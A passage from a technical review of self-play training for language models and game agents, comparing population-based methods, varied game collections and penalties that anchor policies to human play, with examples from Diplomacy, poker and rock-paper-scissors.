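The ablation varies only the population size, so it doesn't show whether breeding new adapters helps. In a separate test, new adapters took 10 to 20 steps to recover their parents' performance. Culls happen every ten steps, so some new adapters may be replaced before they recover.

PopuLoRA also doesn't test the use of past opponents. Its matchmaking comes from AlphaStar's league, but all the members train at the same time, and an adapter that loses its place is no longer used as an opponent. The success rates could rise and fall because both sides are steadily improving or because proposers are returning to types of problem that the solvers have forgotten. Testing late solvers on early proposers' problems would help distinguish these explanations. The benchmarks measure general skill, and the paper doesn't test solvers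 against proposers from outside the run.

### Old checkpoints as teammates and opponents

*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TPAW, a general alignment method in which the current model both cooperates and competes with its earlier checkpoints during training. Methods such as SPIN train a model to prefer target answers to its own, so the training signal shrinks as the model's answers approach the targets. TPAW addresses this weakness. It uses one set of weights to control how much each target answer counts and another to control each team member's contribution.

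Li and colleagues report better results than existing methods on a range of models and benchmarks. As with SPIN, there is no game in the everyday sense, so these results measure the quality of the answers. We can't tell from them whether old checkpoints would stop a poker-playing model from forgetting how to call a bluff.

### Pools of different models

A pool can also contain models with different origins, which are less likely to share blind spots. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained three such pools. The first had nine models, including five versions of Qwen2.5-7B and one of Llama 3.1. The second had eight models from academic projects, and the third had four general models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Phi-4.

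Two models answer the same instruction in a duel, and the rest of the pool scores both answers from 1 to 10. A model's scores count for more if it has done well in its own duels. Each of the eight training rounds has 64 duels. The models then learn either by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer of a pair more likely relative to the worse one, or by GRPO, with the other models' scores as the reward.

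A "leader" chooses the instructions. In game theory, a Stackelberg game is one in which one player commits to a strategy before the others respond. The leader here is EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options whose value changes over time. It picks instruction $k$ out of $K$ with probability

$$p_k = 0.8\,\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{0.2}{K}$$

The weight $w_k$ grows when a duel on that instruction is informative, meaning that the answers are good but not perfect and differ in quality by about the desired amount. The second term prevents any instruction from disappearing completely. In one mathematics run, the choice of instructions was nearly uniform for the first five rounds, and by the end the leader's most heavily weighted instructions had about 1.6 times the average weight.

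Opponents are mismatched early in training and closer in reputation later. In preference learning, both models can still learn from a lopsided duel, because it produces one clearly better answer and one clearly worse one. A win-or-lose game doesn't produce such a pair, so this pattern need not conflict with the finding that players learn the most from even matches.

The main comparison is with Sparta Alignment, an earlier method with the same kind of duels, which chooses instructions uniformly and trains with DPO. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

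| Pool | Sparta (DPO) | Stackelberg (DPO) | Stackelberg (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine specialised models | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Eight academic models | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.544 |
| Four general models | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.609 |

Hahn and colleagues emphasise the scores in the last column, which are up to 7.4 per cent higher than Sparta's. But those runs differ from Sparta's in learning method as well as in the choice of instructions and opponents. When both systems use DPO, Hahn and colleagues' system scores 0.024 higher than Sparta in the first pool, 0.007 higher in the second and slightly lower in the third. In the second pool, none of the ten benchmarks with confidence intervals shows a clear improvement over the best competing method. Hahn and colleagues also report that using reputation to match opponents and to weight judges both helped in ablations.

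Both Sparta and the new method train a pool, so comparing them can't show whether a pool is better than self-play with one model. Models in a pool that judges itself could also come to reward a style that outsiders don't value. The gains on mathematics and code, which have objective answers, suggest that this wasn't the main effect here. Adding a new model to the finished pool as a judge or opponent would test this more directly.

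### A population of programs

The population can also consist of short programs, which take up almost no storage and can play thousands of rounds while a language model writes one response. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning within PSRO with a language model. The method, CSRO, starts with one program and computes the equilibrium mixture of its current programs at each iteration. It then gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of the game and the code of the programs in the mixture, or a summary of that code, and asks for a new program that beats them.

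The simplest version of the method accepts the first program Gemini writes. Another lets Gemini revise a losing program up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve, a system that generates many variations of a program and keeps developing the best. The method stores old strategies as code and never changes Gemini's weights, so it can't cause thinking collapse or make Gemini forget anything.

Unlike the experiments above, this one measured results against new opponents. After 20 rounds, Hennes and colleagues tested the equilibrium mixture against 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, most of them from old competitions. Each match has 1,000 throws, and a player's score is its wins minus its losses. The worst result is the player's average loss to the program that beats it by the most.

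| Player | Average result | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO, first attempt, from summaries | +130.2 | 66.7 |
| CSRO, revised, from summaries | +99.3 | 31.6 |
| CSRO, revised, from code | +159.8 | 37.7 |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | +50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, predicting each move without training | +193.2 | 67.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | +164.8 | 16.3 |

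A player who throws at random averages zero against all 43 programs. PSRO with neural networks did far worse. PSRO should approach an equilibrium in a game like this, but only if it finds good best responses, and these networks evidently didn't. PSRO did much better with programs in place of networks. AlphaEvolve's strong search reduced the worst loss but gave up most of the gains against weak opponents, as expected of a method that aims for equilibrium.

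Contextual regret minimisation, in the last row, is a challenge for the population approach because it has a higher average and a smaller worst loss than any version of CSRO, even though it uses neither a language model nor a population of programs. It learns by self-play, keeping a tally of how much better it would have done with other moves in each situation. Its figures come from an earlier paper, so the conditions may differ slightly.

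The worst loss is also only a lower bound on exploitability, since the 43 programs weren't designed to beat this mixture. The opponents may not be entirely new to Gemini, which could have read about famous rock-paper-scissors programs during pretraining. The table has no program that Gemini wrote without seeing the population, so we can't separate the effect of seeing past opponents from that of Gemini's knowledge of the game.

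### Can more games replace more opponents?

Developers could also vary the games and keep the current model as the only opponent. A habit that wins in one game might then lose in another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale in *GAMESMITH*, starting from SPIRAL's three games.

GPT-5 designed new games and wrote their code within three fixed templates: placing marks on a grid, betting on cards and trading resources. The templates control the rewards and hidden information, so a new game can't corrupt either. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results. This produced 26 new games. With changes to rules, board sizes and notation, the full collection has 336 variants.

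The models first imitated Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself, then trained by self-play for 200 steps of 128 decisions. Spread over 336 variants, that would be only about 76 decisions each, which is a problem for SPIRAL's role baselines because each is a running average for one variant and role. With SPIRAL's settings, five games move a baseline only 23 per cent of the way from its starting value to its true value.

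GameSmith's replacement, CRAB, shares information between variants. For each game, it combines the average result $\bar y$ of the other $K'$ games in the batch with the same rules and role, and a prediction $m$ based on how similar variants have gone:

$$b = \frac{K'\bar y + \kappa m}{K' + \kappa}$$

Suppose the model plays a variant five times as first player and wins four. For one of the wins, the other four results average +0.5. If the prediction is +0.1 and $\kappa = 4$, as in the main experiments, the baseline is +0.3 and the win has an advantage of 0.7. CRAB then subtracts half of an estimate of how good the current position is. Neither the baseline nor this estimate depends on the move the model chose, so subtracting them reduces noise without changing the gradient on average.

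The average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| SPIRAL's games, imitation only | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| SPIRAL's games, imitation and self-play with role baselines | 62.5 | 68.8 | 42.9 | 63.8 |
| Larger collection, imitation only | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
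| Larger collection, imitation and self-play with role baselines | 62.7 | 72.0 | 47.3 | 64.9 |
| Larger collection, imitation and self-play with CRAB | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating a larger model. With the amount of data fixed, using more games made imitation more effective. The 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. But variety did not make self-play more effective under the old baselines. Averaged over the four models, self-play added 0.9 points with SPIRAL's three games and 0.3 with the larger collection. With CRAB, it added 1.6. All three self-play gains may be somewhat too high, because the self-play scores come from selected checkpoints while the imitation scores come from the end of training.

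Li and colleagues also ran both methods with only one game per variant in each batch, so CRAB had no other results to average and relied on its prediction. CRAB still beat the role baselines by 0.6 to 3.1 points. They credit the shared prediction, but the methods also differ in CRAB's estimate of the position. A run without that estimate would show which part matters.

Variety did reduce draws. On SPIRAL's games, the share of drawn games rose from 7–13 per cent early in training to 25–31 per cent at the end. On the larger collection with CRAB, it ended at 5–14 per cent, so more games still had a winner and a loser to learn from.

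To test playing strength, the researchers used 54 variants that neither system had trained on, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the opponent. The figures show the share of best-of-three series won by the 4-billion-parameter models:

| Training games | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL's three games | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| GameSmith's games | 39.7% | 42.5% |

The model trained on more games was stronger, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it was already stronger before self-play. Self-play added 6.8 points with three games and 2.8 with the larger collection. With 702 series per figure, the 2.8-point gain could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two gains. Part of the remaining gap between the models also has little to do with strategy, because the SPIRAL-trained model lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied cell or writing too much.

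So there is little reason to think that varied games can replace varied opponents. The new card games, for instance, change how hands rank but keep the same kind of betting round. A model that never bluffs could keep that habit in all of them, and a copy of itself would never punish it. The Pokémon experiments by Angliss and colleagues suggest the same for small networks, since even an agent trained on 30 teams lost almost every game to a new attacker.

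### Is the current opponent enough?

There is a reasonable case for plain self-play at present scale. SPIRAL and MARSHAL both improved without past opponents in their main configurations, and their worst failures came from removing other components or training against a fixed opponent. One pair of adapters matched PopuLoRA's larger population. In Patwa's card game, agents trained against the current policy did best when training was short. Playing against the current model keeps the match even, needs no extra memory and produces training data from both sides. A developer who uses games only to improve mathematical reasoning also may not care whether the model can be beaten at those games.

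But short runs are poor evidence about cycling, because the early part of a cycle looks like progress. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example with small updates, a full cycle took about 37 updates, and each version beat every version up to half a cycle behind it. If training had stopped after 18 updates, the last checkpoint would have beaten all the earlier ones, and a full round robin would have shown steady improvement, even though the policy was further from equilibrium than at the start. A language model changes much more slowly, so 200 or 400 steps may cover only a fraction of a cycle.

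Small games can also hide cycling. Cycles disappear between perfect tic-tac-toe players, but they could persist in a long negotiation, where a good strategy depends on what the other side expects. The usual measurements miss forgetting too. In AlphaStar's ablation, it showed up only in games against an agent's own past versions.

Adapters are small enough to make a direct comparison practical. Saving one every 20 steps on average, at uneven intervals, would produce 20 past opponents over a 400-step run and take up about a gigabyte. One model could play only its current self, and another could play half its games against the saved versions, with the same number of training responses for both. Playing each final model against its own 20 checkpoints, at 400 games per pairing, would take 16,000 games. Both models would also need to face newly trained attackers, because a short run can look transitive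 even when its strategies are cycling.

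## Can staying close to human language and play prevent collapse?

Training against past checkpoints or populations changes which opponents a model meets, while anchoring changes the model's objective. The model loses reward for moving away from a reference policy, usually a copy of itself from before training or a network that imitates people. In self-play the partner has the same penalty, so it stays near the reference too. Developers can combine the two remedies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that AlphaStar's league training also included a penalty for leaving human-like play, partly to preserve strategic variety.

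### The penalty and its solution

Suppose a player has to choose an action, and action $a$ has an expected value of $Q(a)$. With a reference policy $\tau$, the anchored policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. The solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the action's value, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

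$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

For example, a reference might choose one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, where the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the second action's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.27 while the first stays at 0.9, so the second action's probability becomes 0.27/1.17, or about 0.23.

| Policy | First action (worth 0) | Second action (worth 1) |
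|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Anchored, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Anchored, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| No penalty | 0 | 1 |

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards. If a training method divides rewards by a standard deviation of 0.1, they become ten times larger, and the same $\lambda$ restrains the model a tenth as much.

A strong enough anchor can keep players away from a bad equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting earns $1+q$ more points than cooperating when the partner cooperates with probability $q$. If the reference cooperates 90 per cent of the time, two anchored players in a single round settle at about 64 per cent cooperation with $\lambda = 1$, but at only 5 per cent with $\lambda = 0.2$. Neither player has learned to reciprocate, so a partner who always defects could exploit either one.

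### Diplomacy without human data

The main historical test of anchoring comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players submit their orders at the same time. An attack often needs another player's support, so players form alliances even though only one of them can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

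In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play from random weights. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78 per cent over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. The results were very different in the seven-player version, where the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. Equally good players would average 14.3 per cent in this setup. One of the opponents, SearchBot, adds search to a network that imitates human play.

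| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human-trained start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play from a human-trained start | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did even worse among copies of DORA than DORA did among copies of SearchBot, so the problem wasn't simply that DORA was weak. Two players who agree to attack a third must also agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and a mismatch wastes both orders. The two DORA runs differed only in their random seed and still scored badly with each other, like the Hanabi agents with private conventions. The format exaggerates the problem, because the lone agent always faces six players who share one set of habits. But the agent that started from human play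 did very well against six SearchBots, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

That agent also had some protection against drift. Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results by freezing the human-trained network that proposed moves during training and by stopping early.

### Penalising departures from human play

Jacob and colleagues add a penalty to the search that an agent runs before each move. Their method, piKL, samples up to 30 likely actions per player from a network that imitates people. It then looks for an equilibrium among these actions in which each player maximizes expected reward minus $\lambda$ times their policy's divergence from that network.

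With $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of that network. With $\lambda = 0.001$, piKL scored about 5 per cent higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6 per cent more accurately. A small penalty therefore made play both stronger and more human-like. The advantage was smaller in a mixed pool of eight agents, where piKL scored 32.9 per cent and the best agent without a penalty scored 31.3 per cent, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors.

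*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought the penalty into self-play training with the next agent, Diplodocus. Training drew $\lambda$ at random for each player, so the population included close imitators of people as well as agents that played mostly to win. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$. At that setting, a move a million times less likely than another under the reference needs an expected score only 0.0014 higher to become equally likely. The anchor therefore mainly affected how Diplodocus expected others to play.

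The researchers tested agents in a mixed population of programs and in a tournament where one agent played six people in each game. Each agent played 50 tournament games.

| Agent | Training | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, $\lambda$ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, $\lambda$ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Against a fixed imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
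| DNVI | Self-play from a human-trained start, no penalty | 15% | Not entered |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

DNVI shows that starting from human play isn't enough. Like DORA, it moved away from human play during training, and the two scored nearly the same in games among programs. Differences in search could explain some of the gap between DNVI and Diplodocus, but Diplodocus-High still scored much higher when the agents used the same search settings.

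In games with people, Diplodocus outscored DORA by nearly three standard errors but BRBot by less than one. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament alone doesn't clearly show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot, or prove that it is better than the best human players. BRBot had no penalty on its own moves during training, but it trained with partners that imitated people, and that alone may have provided much of the benefit. In games with other programs, however, BRBot did much worse than Diplodocus, which fits the earlier evidence that a model trained against a fixed opponent learns that opponent's habits.

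### Cicero and the language of negotiation

Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

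Cicero had separate systems for strategy and language. Its planner used networks trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. The planner chose the moves that each message should support, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote candidate messages, and filters removed those that were nonsensical, inconsistent or strategically poor. The language model learned by imitating nearly 13 million messages from human games, not from the results of games, so self-play could not turn its English into a private code. Cicero's results therefore don't show whether a penalty would preserve language in a model that learns to negotiate from reward.

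Later tests also cast doubt on how much the messages contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero won nearly all of them, but people could reliably identify it, and it was less persuasive than the human players. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, three of the seven copies could send messages. The best message system gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages from old games, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. Messages could matter more in games with people, since copies of one agent may need little persuading. Even so, Cicero's record is better evidence for keeping strategy close to human play than for keeping messages close to human language.

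### How an anchor stops a policy from cycling

In fictitious play, the average of past policies converges while the newest policy can keep cycling. An anchor can make the newest policy converge as well, so a developer would not need to store a collection of language models.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a method called magnetic mirror descent. Each update has two penalties:

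$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q_t(a)$ is the current value of each action. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, the "magnet", and the second keeps it near the previous version so that each update is small. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

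In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs push a policy sideways around the equilibrium. With an even mix of the three moves as the magnet, the exponent $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ also shrinks the policy's distance from the equilibrium at each update. If $\eta = 0.1$ and the policy is already close to the equilibrium, each update turns it by about 3 degrees, and a full circle takes about 109 updates. (The circle is longer than in the earlier example because these updates act on the logarithms of the probabilities.)

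| Strength of the magnet | Change in distance per update | After one circle |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | +0.17% | 20% further away |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | −0.83% | 60% closer |

Sokota and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games with a single decision, the current policies converge exponentially fast if the steps are small enough relative to $\alpha$. The result also covers uneven magnets, and a version holds for games with several decisions. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that the current policies also converge under Diplodocus's search method, in which players see only their opponents' sampled actions. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the theory of magnetic mirror descent doesn't yet extend to policies represented by neural networks.

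Experiments with small networks are encouraging. Sokota and colleagues trained agents on two board games with hidden moves, then trained an attacker against each agent for ten million steps. Magnetic mirror descent produced less exploitable agents than neural fictitious self-play or PPO. PPO agents did not reliably become harder to exploit as training continued. However, the researchers tuned the penalties for their own method and left the other methods at default settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

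The newest policy converges to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, which generally isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Sokota and colleagues got closer to Nash equilibria in small games by gradually weakening the penalty or by letting the magnet follow the policy. As of September 2026, *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning in games with hidden information, reported no known proof that magnetic mirror descent converges with either change.

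### Penalties in language-model self-play

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) brings the same idea to language models. It treats alignment with human preferences as a two-player game with a constant total payoff, and it aims to make the newest model converge instead of the average. There is much less evidence about self-play on games and tasks. SPIRAL has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, while MARSHAL has one with a weight of 0.2. The two systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the penalty's effect, and none of the MARSHAL ablations described earlier changed the penalty, so there is no good estimate of what changing it alone would do to either system.

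Some of Kuba and colleagues' runs drifted into nonsense despite a penalty of this kind. The solver overused Python code, which the original model could already write, so the penalty for writing it more often was probably small. Keeping a model close to fluent text does little to stop it from overusing one kind of fluent text.

A rough calculation suggests why a penalty may protect text better than strategy. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of two parts:

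$$D(\text{response}) = D(\text{reasoning}) + \text{average } D(\text{move}\mid\text{reasoning})$$

Suppose that the reference model bluffs 10 per cent of the time with the jack in Kuhn Poker. A model that always bluffs has a move divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.3. At a weight of 0.2, the penalty is 0.46 chips. If the training partner always folds, bluffing gains two chips over passing and folding, so the penalty won't stop the model from always bluffing. But a model whose reasoning drifts by only 0.1 per token over 400 tokens has a divergence of 40 and a penalty of 8 chips. The penalty therefore restrains changes in wording much more than a change of move.

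The same arithmetic makes anchoring a plausible remedy for thinking collapse. If the reference skips its reasoning once in a million responses, a model that always skips it incurs a penalty of at least $0.2 \times \log 10^6$, or about 2.8, which is more than the two-point difference between winning and losing a game. MARSHAL's ablated models had this kind of penalty and no reported loss of reasoning, which fits the prediction but doesn't test it. Researchers could test it by repeating SPIRAL's run without role baselines, once with a penalty and once without, and recording both the length of the reasoning and the variety of moves.

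Keeping a model close to human language may reduce its performance. Besides their theorem on drift and reward, Sullivan and Koller cite an example from training without self-play. DeepSeek's researchers penalised a reasoning model for mixing languages, which made its reasoning easier to read but worsened its performance.

### What the reference gets wrong

An anchor preserves the reference's mistakes as well as its strengths. For example, a reference might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows the strategies that two players anchored to this reference would settle on.

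| Weight of the penalty | Rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.32, 0.22) | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | (0.34, 0.35, 0.31) | 0.03 |

With the stronger penalty, self-play removes almost none of the weakness, however long it runs. Such a run could look stable, with no cycles and no loss of variety, even though an opponent could still win by playing paper.

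Another problem is that a language model's usual reference isn't a model of human play. Diplodocus and Cicero learned from records of people playing Diplomacy, and Cicero's dataset had 125,261 such games. MARSHAL started from Qwen3-4B, a general model that was weak at Kuhn Poker before training. Training the agent to stay close to that model keeps its English readable but also favours poor poker play. Few text games have enough human records to train a better reference.

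Replacing the reference with a newer model from time to time would let the agent move further from the original reference, but it would also let small changes accumulate. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps the same human-imitating policy as the reference throughout training on Hanabi to stop the agent from drifting away from human conventions.

An anchor can also block a good strategy that people rarely or never use. At a weight of 0.2, a winning move that the reference makes once in a million games incurs the same penalty of 2.8 as skipping the reasoning, so preventing thinking collapse would also suppress this move. In a purely competitive game, that may be too great a loss. DORA beat top players at two-player Diplomacy without any human data, although an attacker trained against it won about 90 per cent of their games. A possible compromise is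 to penalise departures from the reference strongly in the reasoning text and more weakly in the choice of move. Diplodocus made a similar distinction by expecting human-like play from others while leaving its own play almost unrestricted.
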